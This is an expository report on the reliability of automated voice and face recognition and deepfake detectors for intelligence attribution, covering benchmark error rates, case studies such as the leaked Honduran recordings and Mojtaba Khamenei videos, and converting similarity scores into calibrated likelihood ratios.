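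In a follow-up, *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2026), Singer, Greenberg and colleagues at NIST examine how the results varied with the amount of known speech, the type of sound, the language and the number of people talking. Villalba and colleagues measured several of these effects in their own system. The figures below are for the version with unrestricted training data, which they recalibrated after the evaluation.

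| Recordings compared | Equal error rate | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of sound | 2.98% | 0.269 |
| Telephone against video | 3.77% | 0.393 |
| Same language | 3.16% | 0.311 |
| Different languages | 3.59% | 0.350 |

Comparing a telephone call with a video raised the error score by 46 per cent. A telephone line removes the higher frequencies and compresses the rest, so the embeddings partly reflect the line. Adding thousands of speakers from online videos to the training data improved the results for both matched and mismatched sound, but the gap between them stayed almost the same. This mismatch is common in intelligence work, where the unknown voice may come from an intercepted call and the known voice from a televised speech.

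A change of language had a smaller effect, raising the cost by 12 per cent in this version and 5 per cent in the one trained on NIST's specified data. But the team had recordings of 20 Tunisian volunteers to help adapt its software. An agency without samples in the target's language should expect a larger increase.

Having several people in a recording also made little difference in this evaluation. Separating the speakers before comparing them lowered the error scores of JHU-MIT's individual systems by at most 5 per cent. The team looked at the videos and found that most contained only one or two voices, with the target doing most of the talking.

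Overlapping speech is a much bigger problem. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems on recordings of meetings. The average equal error rate was 4.8 per cent with light overlap and 17.6 per cent with heavy overlap. In a second, more difficult collection, it rose from 14.8 to 30.0 per cent. A hidden microphone in a busy room is likely to record this sort of speech.

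### Short recordings

NIST's shortest test recordings contained about five seconds of speech. Length mattered less between five seconds and a minute than the teams had expected. When Cumani and colleagues gave their software the duration of each recording, the error rate fell only from 7.82 to 7.69 per cent. Greenberg and colleagues report that some systems did better with three known samples of ten seconds each than with three of sixty seconds each.

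Automated voice recognition makes many more errors on clips shorter than about three seconds. Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 systems, whose average equal error rate rose from 4.7 per cent on three-second clips of celebrities to 31.2 per cent on half-second clips. On Chinese recordings of the same lengths, it rose from 15.6 to 36.1 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

Voice recognition is less accurate on very short clips, but training on such clips recovers part of the lost accuracy. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard system's error rate rose from 2.4 per cent on three-second clips to 18.4 per cent on one-second clips. Retraining it on one-second clips reduced the one-second error rate to 10.3 per cent, and a method that fills in missing information from a stored archive of voice features reduced it to 8.3 per cent.

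Having plenty of speech from a known speaker doesn't fully make up for a short recording of an unknown one. In one test in *DAME* (2026), the baseline system's error rate was 4.33 per cent when the known sample lasted five seconds and the unknown one lasted one second, compared with 1.02 per cent when both were full length. An analyst who has hours of a commander's speeches is still limited by the short unknown recording if it contains only an order shouted over a radio.

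### Adding the face

Combining voice and face recognition can greatly reduce errors. JHU-MIT's system, in the version with unrestricted training data, had an equal error rate of 4.18 per cent for voices alone, 2.07 per cent for faces alone and 0.83 per cent for the two together. Its cost scores were 0.415, 0.169 and 0.087 respectively. These voice tests all compared a telephone call with a video, so their error rate was higher than the 3.60 per cent for the full set of audio tests.

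The team converted each score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and added the two values. This is correct only if the voice and face systems make independent errors, which is plausible when one depends on the microphone and the other on the camera. The voice and the face must also belong to the same person. A propaganda film may show a leader while a narrator speaks, and a forger may have fabricated both. Adding the two values in such cases could make a false identification look stronger.

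### Why celebrity benchmarks give much lower error rates

Developers usually advertise results on VoxCeleb, a collection of more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the equal error rate on VoxCeleb's original test list fell from 8.8 per cent with an older statistical method to 0.8 per cent with neural networks. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports 0.12 per cent.

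A system of the same design ranked first among the 18 that Shangguan and colleagues tested, but its equal error rate averaged 9.96 per cent over 11 kinds of recording. The five best systems had error rates of about 20 to 22 per cent on accents and dialects. When the known and unknown speech came from different kinds of programme or setting, their rates were 26 to 27 per cent.

Part of the gap arises because many systems are trained on a second VoxCeleb collection, also made from celebrity videos, so the test closely resembles their training data. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a network trained on videos of more than 110,000 people. The network's error rate was 0.76 per cent on the original VoxCeleb list. On NIST's 2024 recordings it was 8.06 per cent, even after further training on telephone speech.

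Barahona and colleagues trained a different network in two ways, first with all the sound reduced to telephone quality and then with a mixture of full-quality and telephone-quality sound. On VoxCeleb, the error rate was 2.42 per cent with telephone-quality sound alone and 1.65 per cent with the mixture. On NIST's recordings, the rates were nearly the same, at 7.59 and 7.53 per cent. The mixture looks like the better choice for an agency that handles both calls and videos.

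The error rate also depends on which strangers a speaker is compared with. VoxCeleb has a harder list that compares people only with others of the same sex and nationality. The baseline system in *DAME* had an error rate of 2.03 per cent on that list, about twice the 1.02 per cent it had on an easier one. Intelligence analysts often have to distinguish between men of similar age from the same region, a task closer to the harder list.

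The averages from Shangguan and colleagues may overstate the errors an agency would see if it can adapt its software, because the researchers tested every system as released, without tuning it to the new recordings. After training on a collection of Chinese celebrity recordings, the w2v-BERT design had an error rate of 4.67 per cent on that collection's test. This is far lower than the rate untuned systems usually achieve on difficult material, but still about 40 times the rate on VoxCeleb.

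NIST's evaluation is the better guide for intelligence work, since it mixed telephone calls with videos and the teams had some chance to adapt. But its speakers were cooperative volunteers with no reason to hide who they were, so its equal error rates of roughly 4 to 7 per cent are probably optimistic for covert recordings. An agency can get a better estimate by testing its system on recordings of known people, made in the same way as the recordings it has to judge.

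### Illness, stress, shouting and disguise

Infections can change voice quality by affecting breathing and the vocal folds. Tiredness alters the timing and frequency of speech, and mental strain tends to make people speak louder and at a higher pitch. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on all of these, but most of the experiments measured changes in sound rather than how many extra errors a recognition system would make.

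Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, tested voice recognition models on recordings of actors speaking in different emotional tones. The average equal error rate was 8.3 per cent when both recordings were neutral, 25.6 per cent when the known sample was neutral and the unknown one fearful, and 19.1 per cent when both were fearful. Acted fear may differ from real fear. A good system would probably do better than these averages, because five of the 12 models had no specific training in telling speakers apart.

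The direction of the effect still matters for intelligence work, because a hostage reading a statement under threat will probably sound different from the same person in a family video. An analyst who can find a known recording made in a similar emotional state should use it, since matching the emotion reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Yang and colleagues cite tests in which systems also performed much worse when comparing shouted or whispered speech with normal speech. People would often shout orders during fighting and whisper in conversations while hiding.

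Speakers can also change their voices deliberately. Common disguises include speaking in falsetto, whispering, talking through the nose and putting on an accent. Anatomy and lifelong habits limit what people can change, so some information about the speaker may survive. Disguise mainly causes misses, so if a person had reason to disguise his voice, a low score is only weak evidence that he isn't the speaker. Impersonating somebody else can cause a false match, and voice cloning software has made impersonation much easier.

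### Speakers whom systems find difficult

A minority of speakers can produce a disproportionate share of errors. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of four generations of speaker recognition technology in which average accuracy improved but some people remained difficult to recognise throughout. A system with a low average error rate may therefore still be unreliable for the particular person an analyst needs to identify.

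Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which speakers the software will handle poorly. *Exploring individual speaker characteristics within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* (2024) found that including vowels in the sample generally improved performance, but made almost no difference for some speakers. Speakers' pitch and voice quality also did little to explain poor results. The study discusses a measure that would flag difficult speakers before a comparison. Until one exists, an agency that has several recordings of a target can compare them with one another. If the software often fails to match them, a low score against an unknown recording is weak evidence that someone else is speaking.

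### The argument against "voiceprints"

The word "voiceprint", which suggests that a voice identifies its owner as a fingerprint does, began in intelligence work. During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories studied whether spectrograms, pictures of sound energy over time, could identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio. Their classified 1944 report was cautious, according to Yang and colleagues. It listed emotion, microphones and disguise among the things that could change a voice, and it proposed collecting data on how common each vocal feature was. There is no record of a successful field test.

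In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell, promoted a simpler method in which examiners compared spectrograms mainly by eye, and reported that they were right 99.65 per cent of the time. A larger study published in 1972 gave 29 trained examiners tasks closer to real cases. They made false identifications in about 6 per cent and false eliminations in about 13 per cent. FBI examiners later reported error rates below 1 per cent, but they reached a decision in only about a third of their comparisons. In 1979 the US National Research Council concluded that the method's assumptions lacked adequate scientific support and urged great caution.

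Yang and colleagues argue that engineers have revived the same mistake in modern software, where they often call an embedding a voiceprint. They note that one person's voice varies between occasions, and that the ranges of different people overlap. Embeddings have the same problem, since they also retain traces of the words spoken, the length of the recording and the equipment. Recordings of two different people can therefore get a high score, and two recordings of the same person can get a low one. Low error rates on a benchmark show that software can usually separate those speakers in those conditions, but not that each voice is unique.

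Not all researchers agree. *Human Voice is Unique*, a 2025 paper by Singh and Raj that Yang and colleagues themselves list, proposes a way to estimate the probability that two people have the same voice. Even if that probability proved to be tiny, an analyst may find it hard to tell two people apart from a few seconds of speech altered by a telephone or microphone.

The dispute affects how analysts should report a result. Saying that a recording "matches his voiceprint" implies that nobody else could have produced it. Yang and colleagues recommend stating how much better the evidence fits one speaker than another from a relevant group, and the conditions under which the method has been tested.

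### The audio tool used against Ibrahim Biari

The published account of Israel's killing of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, describes AI being used to locate his calls, not to recognise his voice. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that Israeli intelligence had intercepted Biari's calls but could not find him. An AI tool then analysed background sounds such as sonic booms and airstrikes to estimate where the calls came from. Israel bombed the area on October 31, 2023, and killed him. Human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths.

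Locating a call and recognising the caller are different tasks, so a tool could locate a call correctly when the analysts had the wrong man, or place the right man in the wrong building. Ynetnews does not explain how Israeli intelligence knew that the voice was Biari's. It cites two Israeli officials as saying that later improvements made the tool more accurate at identifying individuals, but it gives no error rate for either task.

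## Checking whether the recording is genuine

The tests of face and voice recognition described so far used recordings of real people, but analysts can't assume that the recordings they receive are genuine. Developers of voice-cloning software try to reproduce whatever makes a voice sound like its owner, and speaker recognition compares much the same features. A good clone of a commander's voice should therefore score as a match, and a better clone should score higher. The same applies to a generated video of his face. A high similarity score is evidence that the voice or face resembles his, but it can't show that he spoke the words or stood in front of the camera.

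Attribution now requires checking both whether the recording resembles the named person and whether it really came from that person. Old footage can be presented as new, so the date also needs checking. A genuine video of a leader from five years ago passes the first two checks but doesn't show that he is still alive. Fakes also make denial easier, because a person caught on a genuine recording can plausibly call it a forgery.

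### How detectors work

Developers build detectors of synthetic speech by training a neural network on labelled examples of genuine and fake speech. The network learns the traces that speech-generating software tends to leave, and doesn't try to identify the speaker. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* (2026) describes a public training set of 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes from six systems. *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026), a report by the Spanish laboratory Graudio Forensics, describes a commercial detector that gives an overall percentage and a separate score for each half-second. The separate scores can show an examiner where somebody may have inserted a false passage.

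Some video detectors analyse each frame separately and average the results, while others track how the picture changes from frame to frame.

As with face matches, the probability that a recording is fake depends partly on how common fakes are in the material, so a detector's percentage does not give that probability. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine recordings. If 50 of 1,000 recordings are fake, it will flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine recordings, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. If 500 are fake, only one warning in ten will be wrong. An analyst looking at leaked recordings of a politician rarely knows which of these rates of fakes is closer to the real one.

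### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, a score of how well a detector separates fake recordings from genuine ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. In *DF26* (2026), two video detectors scored 0.94 and 0.92 on an established test collection, but only 0.50 and 0.63 on a new one built to test detectors on unfamiliar generators. Both people and detectors had more trouble with videos made by animating a still photograph. This is a concern for intelligence work because photographs of leaders are easy to find.

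Detectors also become less accurate when the subject matter changes. The best video detector in *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.80. Some general-purpose detectors scored about 0.94 on general scenes but around 0.5 on collections of faces, and detectors designed for faces did much worse on general scenes.

Researchers made many of the fakes in earlier test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service. Open-source detectors had a lower AUC (a measure of how well they separate real from fake) than on the earlier sets, by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and forensic analysts still outperformed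 them. The fakes date from 2024, and generators and detectors have changed since then.

For voices, *AUDDT* (2025) reports that one detector averaged about 71 per cent accuracy across collections of speech. Its accuracy was close to chance on recordings gathered from real-world sources, and far worse than chance on a collection of replayed recordings, where it was right only 8.7 per cent of the time.

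Results from real investigations are rarer. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, runs a service that connects journalists and others with forensic experts. Detection tools were highly accurate on a video of a person speaking clearly to the camera with no background noise, but most suspicious recordings are not like that. In 36 per cent of the cases WITNESS analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result because of heavy compression, a lack of suitable training data or similar problems.

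### Why compression and new software cause errors

A detector learns to recognise the traces left by the generators in its training set, and new software may leave different traces. This is a particular problem for intelligence analysts, because a hostile service could use a generator that no detector's developer has seen.

Telephone networks, messaging apps and video sites compress recordings, which removes some traces of manipulation and adds other artefacts. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that even ordinary JPEG compression significantly reduced the performance of image detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors tested had an AUC above 0.60 on a collection of more than 500,000 high-quality fakes.

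*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measures a newer form of the problem, caused by neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress speech. A standard detector's error score was 8.28 on the original files, but it averaged 23.53 across seven neural codecs and reached 43.31 with the worst one. Training the detector on speech from all the codecs barely changed the average (23.44) but raised the score on the original files to 18.04. Such training can teach a detector to treat signs of compression as signs of forgery, so it may flag a genuine recording just because someone sent it through an app.

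### The leaked Honduran recordings

In late April 2026, the Spanish outlets Diario Red and Canal Red and the website Hondurasgate.ch published 37 recordings, supposedly of private conversations from the previous four months. In some of them, a voice attributed to Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras, discusses a media operation against the left-wing governments of Mexico and Colombia. Hernández says the recordings are false. Pablo Iglesias, who founded the two Spanish outlets, conceded that "the only evidence is what is said in the audio", according to MercoPress's *'Honduras Gate' audios linking Milei to a disinformation network stir controversy* (2026).

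The publishers said that a tool from the voice technology company Phonexia had shown the recordings were not made with AI. Phonexia denies that its software was used in the analysis. The publishers told Drop Site News (*Hondurasgate*) that they had used ordinary commercial access to the tool. Even by their account, the analysis did not identify the speakers.

Drop Site then commissioned Earshot, a nonprofit that investigates sound, to examine three of the files, two attributed to Hernández and one to Nasry Asfura, the current president. Earshot used a program called Resemblyzer to compare the voices with known recordings of the two men. It also checked breaths, hesitations, background noise, room sound and microphone distortion for signs of AI. These checks were essential because Resemblyzer might also match a good clone. Earshot concluded that the recordings were authentic and probably not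 AI-generated, but with only moderate confidence because the sound was of telephone quality.

Hernández presented a competing report he had commissioned from Graudio Forensics, according to El Comercio's *Juan Orlando Hernández niega que participe en una campaña contra México*. The laboratory's detector gave one recording a 76 per cent probability of containing synthetic speech and a second recording 72 per cent. The first also had 64 breaks in the signal, which the examiner considered consistent with deliberate editing. The second had no such breaks but lacked sound in several frequency bands.

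The percentages make these findings look like stronger evidence of forgery than they are. The examiner worked from MP3 copies of YouTube videos and found traces of an earlier compression format. He wrote that he could not reach a conclusive answer without the original files and the recording device. Compression can mislead a detector, and a publisher who trims a genuine recording also leaves cuts.

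*Hondurasgate* (2026), a case report dated May 26, gives the results from two more companies, Deep Media and Cauth AI. They examined three recordings attributed to Hernández and referred by the Honduran news site Criterio.hn. Both companies judged one recording probably real and the other two possibly manipulated. Deep Media had first found signs of manipulation in all three, and it stressed that the evidence was not conclusive. Cauth AI's team did not listen to the files. It relied on patterns within each recording and disregarded the overall results from detectors that might not have been trained on telephone-quality sound.

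The recording that both companies judged probably real has the same title as the one Graudio Forensics gave 72 per cent. The examiners may have disagreed partly because they used different copies and different software. Earshot may have examined other recordings from the leak. On balance, the evidence weakly favours that one recording being genuine, but most of the 37 recordings remain untested. A forger could mix real recordings with false ones, so each would need its own examination.

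### Videos of Mojtaba Khamenei

The videos of Iran's supreme leader that have circulated without any verified public appearance raise different problems. On March 20, 2026, the state broadcaster IRIB released footage of him teaching religion, without giving a date or place, according to Free Press Journal. The undated clip that the Mehr news agency released on August 8 lasts 12 seconds and shows him sitting and talking with several people. Mehr described it as "released for the first time", which doesn't establish when it was filmed. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) notes that Mehr also didn't name the people around him, which might have helped to date the clip.

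An Iranian source told the Russian news agency TASS that the Mehr clip predated Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment, according to Govorit Moskva's *В Иране назвали опубликованное видео с Моджабой Хаменеи старым*. Later in August another agency, Fars, released more undated footage, which webindia123's *Iranian media releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) describes as archival.

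If these clips are old but genuine, face recognition should match them to Khamenei and a detector should find nothing wrong. Both results would be correct, but neither would show whether he is alive and well now. A recent video might produce a lower similarity score than an old one, because he reportedly suffered severe facial injuries in the airstrike that killed his father on February 28.

Another video appears to be entirely fabricated. It supposedly showed Khamenei entering a military operations room with an image of Israel's Dimona nuclear site on display. NewsX's *Mojtaba Khamenei Makes First Public Appearance* (2026) traces it to an April 5 post on X, which said Iran had released it. Payne (2026), in *Official Iranian Accounts Did NOT Publish Video Of Mojtaba Khamenei*, found no sign of an official release. The footage also had unnatural lighting, blurred features and glitches between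 frames, and a commercial detector rated it 71.1 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

That figure is almost the same as the 72 per cent for the disputed Honduran recording, but the other evidence of fabrication is much stronger here. The search for an official release was particularly useful because it tested the video's claimed source, regardless of how realistic the picture looked.

On November 22, media linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that supposedly showed the March meeting at which senior clerics chose Khamenei. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, an opinion article hostile to the government, compares the video with official accounts. About 30 clerics are visible, although 59 supposedly attended. Persian-language channels identified the room as a convention centre in Qom, but one of the clerics had said the meeting was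 at a mosque. These discrepancies deserve investigation, but the camera may not have shown everyone, and the cleric may have been wrong about the place. Even if the footage of the meeting is genuine, it does not show Khamenei's present condition, because the video's images of him came from an archive.

### Provenance, dates and second sources

Recognition software and detectors both analyse the recording's content, while provenance is its history: who made it, on what device, and who has handled it since. An examiner who has the original file and the device can check whether the two are consistent and whether anyone has edited the file. A copy from a video site has usually lost much of that evidence.

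Laboratories protect files with a hash, a code calculated from the contents that changes if anybody alters them. Graudio Forensics calculated hashes for its two recordings, but only after downloading them from YouTube. The hashes can show whether the laboratory's copies have changed since then, but not whether anybody tampered with the recordings before the download.

The publishers of the Honduran recordings posted them in their original formats but did not reveal who had supplied them. They may have had good reason to protect the source, but outsiders can't check how the source obtained the conversations or whether they had a motive to forge them. An agency that intercepts a call itself is in a better position because it knows the time, the line and the equipment, but it still has to consider whether the caller was using a cloned voice.

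Dating a recording means finding the earliest and latest times it could have been made. The first known copy sets the latest time. Fact-checkers used this method to rule out the clip of Khamenei's supposed first public appearance. The earliest time has to come from something in the recording, such as a new building or a remark about a recent event. A remark helps only if the recording is genuine, since a forger can make a cloned voice say anything.

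A second source can provide evidence that the recording doesn't contain. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) discusses two reported cases of AI impersonation in which protection depended on information outside the sound and picture. For a disputed telephone call, the other person's device or the telephone company's records could help establish whether the call took place, but they would not confirm every word of it.

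The second source must have its own knowledge of the facts. Ten outlets that republish Mehr's clip all rely on Mehr. Iranian officials say they have met Khamenei, and one diplomat described a seven-hour meeting between him and the president, according to Hindustan Times' *'Mojtaba Khamenei is healthy, attended father's funeral', says Iranian diplomat*. But these officials serve the government whose claims need checking. *Amid reports of health, new Mojtaba Khamenei's video surfaces* relays the broadcaster Iran International's very different account, in which the president met Khamenei for a few minutes in a dark car, could not see his face and was unsure whether the voice was his. That account is third-hand, so it is also weak evidence.

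## Turning a similarity score into a weight of evidence

Once an analyst has reason to believe that a recording is genuine, they have to decide how much a match should count. Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* that a higher similarity score is stronger evidence for the same person than a lower score from the same system, but that the size of the score doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A score of 0.87, or of 98 on another system's scale, is not the probability that the samples come from the same person.

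To turn a score into a probability, the analyst needs to know how often such a score occurs when two recordings come from the same person, and how often it occurs when they come from different people. The analyst also needs an estimate of how likely the named man was to be the speaker before the comparison.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares the two frequencies:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if it is the same person / probability of the evidence if it is a different person

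Suppose that in a test, 20 per cent of same-person pairs score close to 0.87, say between 0.86 and 0.88, and 0.02 per cent of different-person pairs do. The likelihood ratio is 20 / 0.02, or 1,000. A ratio below 1 would support the conclusion that the samples come from different people, and a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

It is tempting to conclude that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the speaker is the named man. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a likelihood ratio does not give the probability that he made the recording. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the missing step. Here S stands for the same person, D for different people and E for the evidence:

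P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / P(E)

P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) / P(E)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which appears in both:

P(S given E) / P(D given E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given D)]

In words:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an intercepted call yields a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of a certain commander. Other intelligence shows that the caller was one of 100 men in a compound, all equally likely, and that the commander was among them. The prior probability that he was the caller is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

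If the caller could instead have been any of a million men in the region, the prior odds that he is the commander are 1 to 999,999. The posterior odds are then about 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The voice evidence is the same as before, but there are so many other men that the caller is still about 1,000 times as likely to be one of them as to be the commander.

### Where the prior comes from

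*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) describes the prior odds as the decision maker's belief. In court, the forensic practitioner therefore reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the judge or jury, but an intelligence analyst often has to supply both.

The firmest basis for a prior is usually a count of the men who could have been in the building, used the phone or belonged to the unit that made the film. Past results can also help. If 40 of the last 200 tips from one kind of source proved right, a new tip of that kind has a prior of about one in five. But agencies often never learn whether an identification was right, so these records may be incomplete.

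When the prior is uncertain, the analyst can calculate the probability for both ends of a plausible range. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a prior of 1 in 500 gives a probability of 67 per cent and a prior of 1 in 20 gives 98 per cent. If a commander would act differently on those two figures, better information about who was in the area may help more than a better voice comparison.

Each piece of intelligence should enter the calculation only once. Suppose an informant names a man after watching a propaganda film, and the agency then compares the man's face with the same film. The informant's judgement and the similarity score rest on the same pictures, so the analyst can't put one into the prior and treat the other as new evidence. The same problem arises when a face search produced the name, because repeating the comparison with the same software adds nothing. The prior should then be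 the probability assigned to the man before the search. Writing the prior down before seeing any score makes such overlap easier to notice.

### Choosing the comparison population

The denominator of the likelihood ratio depends on who else the speaker might be. Morrison and colleagues define the relevant population as the one the speaker would have come from if he were not the named person. It may be a very large group, a small one or a single other man. The invented figures below assume, as before, that 20 per cent of same-person pairs produce the observed score.

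| Who the speaker was, if not the named man | Probability of the score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any man who speaks the language | 0.02% | 1,000 |
| A man who speaks the same dialect | 0.2% | 100 |
| His brother | 2% | 10 |
| An excellent imitator or voice clone | 20% | 1 |

The comparison cannot distinguish a perfect clone of a voice from the real one, so in that case the analyst has to rely on the checks for forgery. Often there are several possible alternatives. If the speaker is someone else, there might be a 10 per cent chance that he is the brother and a 90 per cent chance that he is some other speaker of the dialect. The probability of the score under these alternatives is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then about 53, roughly half what it would be without the brother.

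The prior and the ratio must refer to the same population. Suppose a million men speak the language, 100,000 of them speak the dialect, and only speakers of the dialect ever produce such a score. An analyst who starts from the million should use the ratio of 1,000, and one who starts from the 100,000 should use the ratio of 100. Both get odds of about 1 to 1,000. An analyst who narrows the prior to speakers of the dialect but keeps the ratio of 1,000 gets odds of about 1 to 100, which is ten times too high because this counts the dialect twice.

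In a criminal trial, the defence can propose that the face or voice belongs to someone else, such as the suspect's brother. An intelligence case has no defence, so someone in the agency has to consider alternatives such as a brother or an imitator.

For faces, the review *Automated face recognition in forensic science* describes three ways to obtain scores for pairs of different people. An expert can compare everybody in the relevant population with the probe image, with the suspect's reference photograph, or with one another. Using the probe preserves the effect of its blur and angle on the scores. Comparing a sharp reference photograph with other sharp photographs loses that effect and tends to produce higher scores. Comparing only members of the population requires no picture of the suspect, but it supports a conclusion only about two images in general, not about this suspect. The review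 also warns against filling the population with the closest lookalikes from a search, because this makes the evidence seem weaker than it is.

The same-person scores can likewise come from the suspect's own photographs or from other people's. In a test cited in the review, which covered five people, the two methods put the evidence in the same band of a verbal scale 59.2 per cent of the time on average, but only 28.5 per cent for two of the five. Five people are too few for a general rule, but the result suggests that an agency should collect several pictures of an important target if it can.

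### Similarity and typicality

Two recordings may be alike because the same person is speaking in both or because many people sound like that. A shared regional accent is therefore weaker evidence of a single speaker than a shared, rare way of speaking. Cosine similarity ignores how typical the voices are, whereas PLDA, the other scoring method described earlier, takes this into account. Morrison and Poh argue that later calibration cannot adequately correct a score that leaves typicality out.

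Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, defend the use of simpler scores. They prove that using more information correctly never makes decisions worse on average, though it can make a particular decision worse. A score carries only some of the information in the full set of measurements, so a likelihood ratio based on it is less informed but not wrong.

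Using the full measurements is also difficult. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, notes that the usual statistical models fit them badly, so practitioners correct the ratios afterwards, and the results are no longer simply similarity divided by typicality. Vergeer trained such a model the way engineers train neural networks and tested it on glass fragments. It reduced the main error measure by a factor of 4.5 compared with earlier models of its kind, but a system with the usual correction still did 1.5 times better.

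An analyst whose software reports only similarity can still use the result if the agency has calibrated it. The resulting likelihood ratio will tend to be too high for people with ordinary faces or voices and too low for those with unusual ones.

### Calibration by logistic regression

Calibration converts scores into likelihood ratios. The agency first collects pairs of recordings of known people from the relevant population, some pairs from the same person and some from two different people. In each pair, one recording should resemble the case recording of the unknown speaker, and the other should resemble that of the known speaker. Morrison and Poh give the example of a lively mobile phone call and a subdued police interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. For that case, the agency should pair calls with interviews, because pairs of calls would give misleading ratios.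 It should also avoid recordings used to train the recognition software.

The software then scores every pair, and logistic regression estimates the odds that a pair with a given score comes from one person. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the score, and it finds the line that makes the known answers most probable. These odds partly reflect the mix of pairs. With 500 same-person pairs and 5,000 different-person pairs, the prior odds in the collection are 1 to 10, so the agency multiplies the fitted odds by 10 to leave only the weight of the score. The result has the form:

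log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

Suppose that a is −5.7 and b is 10 for clear recordings of the same type. A score of 0.87 then gives a logarithm of 3, or a ratio of 1,000. If a is −2 and b is 4 for telephone calls compared with videos, the same score gives a logarithm of 1.48, or a ratio of about 30. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency can't use one conversion table for every case.

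The method estimates only two numbers, a and b. By contrast, Morrison and Poh describe a common model of raw voice measurements with 85,988 values to estimate, far more than the available recordings can usually support.

Finally, the agency tests the whole system on pairs from people it has not used before. If the calibration is good, a stated ratio of 1,000 will occur about 1,000 times as often among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) examines how recipients of an expert opinion can use such tests to work out their own ratio for it. If stated ratios near 1,000 turn up in 10 per cent of same-person tests and 0.1 per cent of different-person tests, the recipient should treat a stated 1,000 as 100.

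People's judgements can also be converted into likelihood ratios. In *Aural and automatic forensic speaker recognition in mismatched conditions*, Alexander, Dessimoz and Botti (2005) calculated these ratios for a machine and for 90 listeners without phonetic training. Both were less accurate when the two recordings were made in different conditions, such as over a landline and a mobile phone.

### Measuring the quality of the ratios

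The usual measure of such a system is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It is the average of two averages:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-person pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio the system gave each pair. For a same-person pair, a ratio of 100 adds a penalty of 0.014. A ratio of 1 adds 1, a mildly misleading ratio of 1/2 adds 1.6, and a badly misleading ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7. The penalty therefore depends on both whether a ratio points the wrong way and how strongly it does so.

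A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0. A system that gives every pair a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. If the Cllr is above 1, using the ratios is worse on average than ignoring them. Morrison and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. An uncalibrated system has a Cllr of 1.068, and calibrating it lowers the Cllr to 0.698 without making the system any better at telling voices apart. A second calibrated system, which is better at telling voices apart, has a Cllr of 0.307.

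Beyond those fixed points, nobody has established what a good value is. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, of which 80 reported a Cllr. The best values for each set of data ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.662 for faces. The values depended so much on the data that the review found no clear pattern. A buyer can compare two systems tested on the same recordings, but a vendor's Cllr from another collection means little.

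The Cllr also gives equal weight to evidence that wrongly supports a match and evidence that wrongly opposes one. But an agency looking for one man among a million has to worry much more about strangers who receive very high likelihood ratios. Van Lierop and colleagues mention a related graph, the empirical cross-entropy plot, which shows performance at different prior odds. The agency should look at the part of the graph that matches its own prior odds.

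### The 2021 consensus on voice comparison

The statement by Morrison and colleagues gives the most detailed recommendations for testing a voice comparison system for a particular case. Its 13 authors include staff of the German federal police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They recommend that practitioners state which alternatives they are comparing, calibrate and test the system on recordings like those in the case, and report the Cllr and a graph of all the ratios from the test. They say a practitioner who cannot obtain suitable test results, or whose results show poor calibration, should stop before comparing the recordings in the case.

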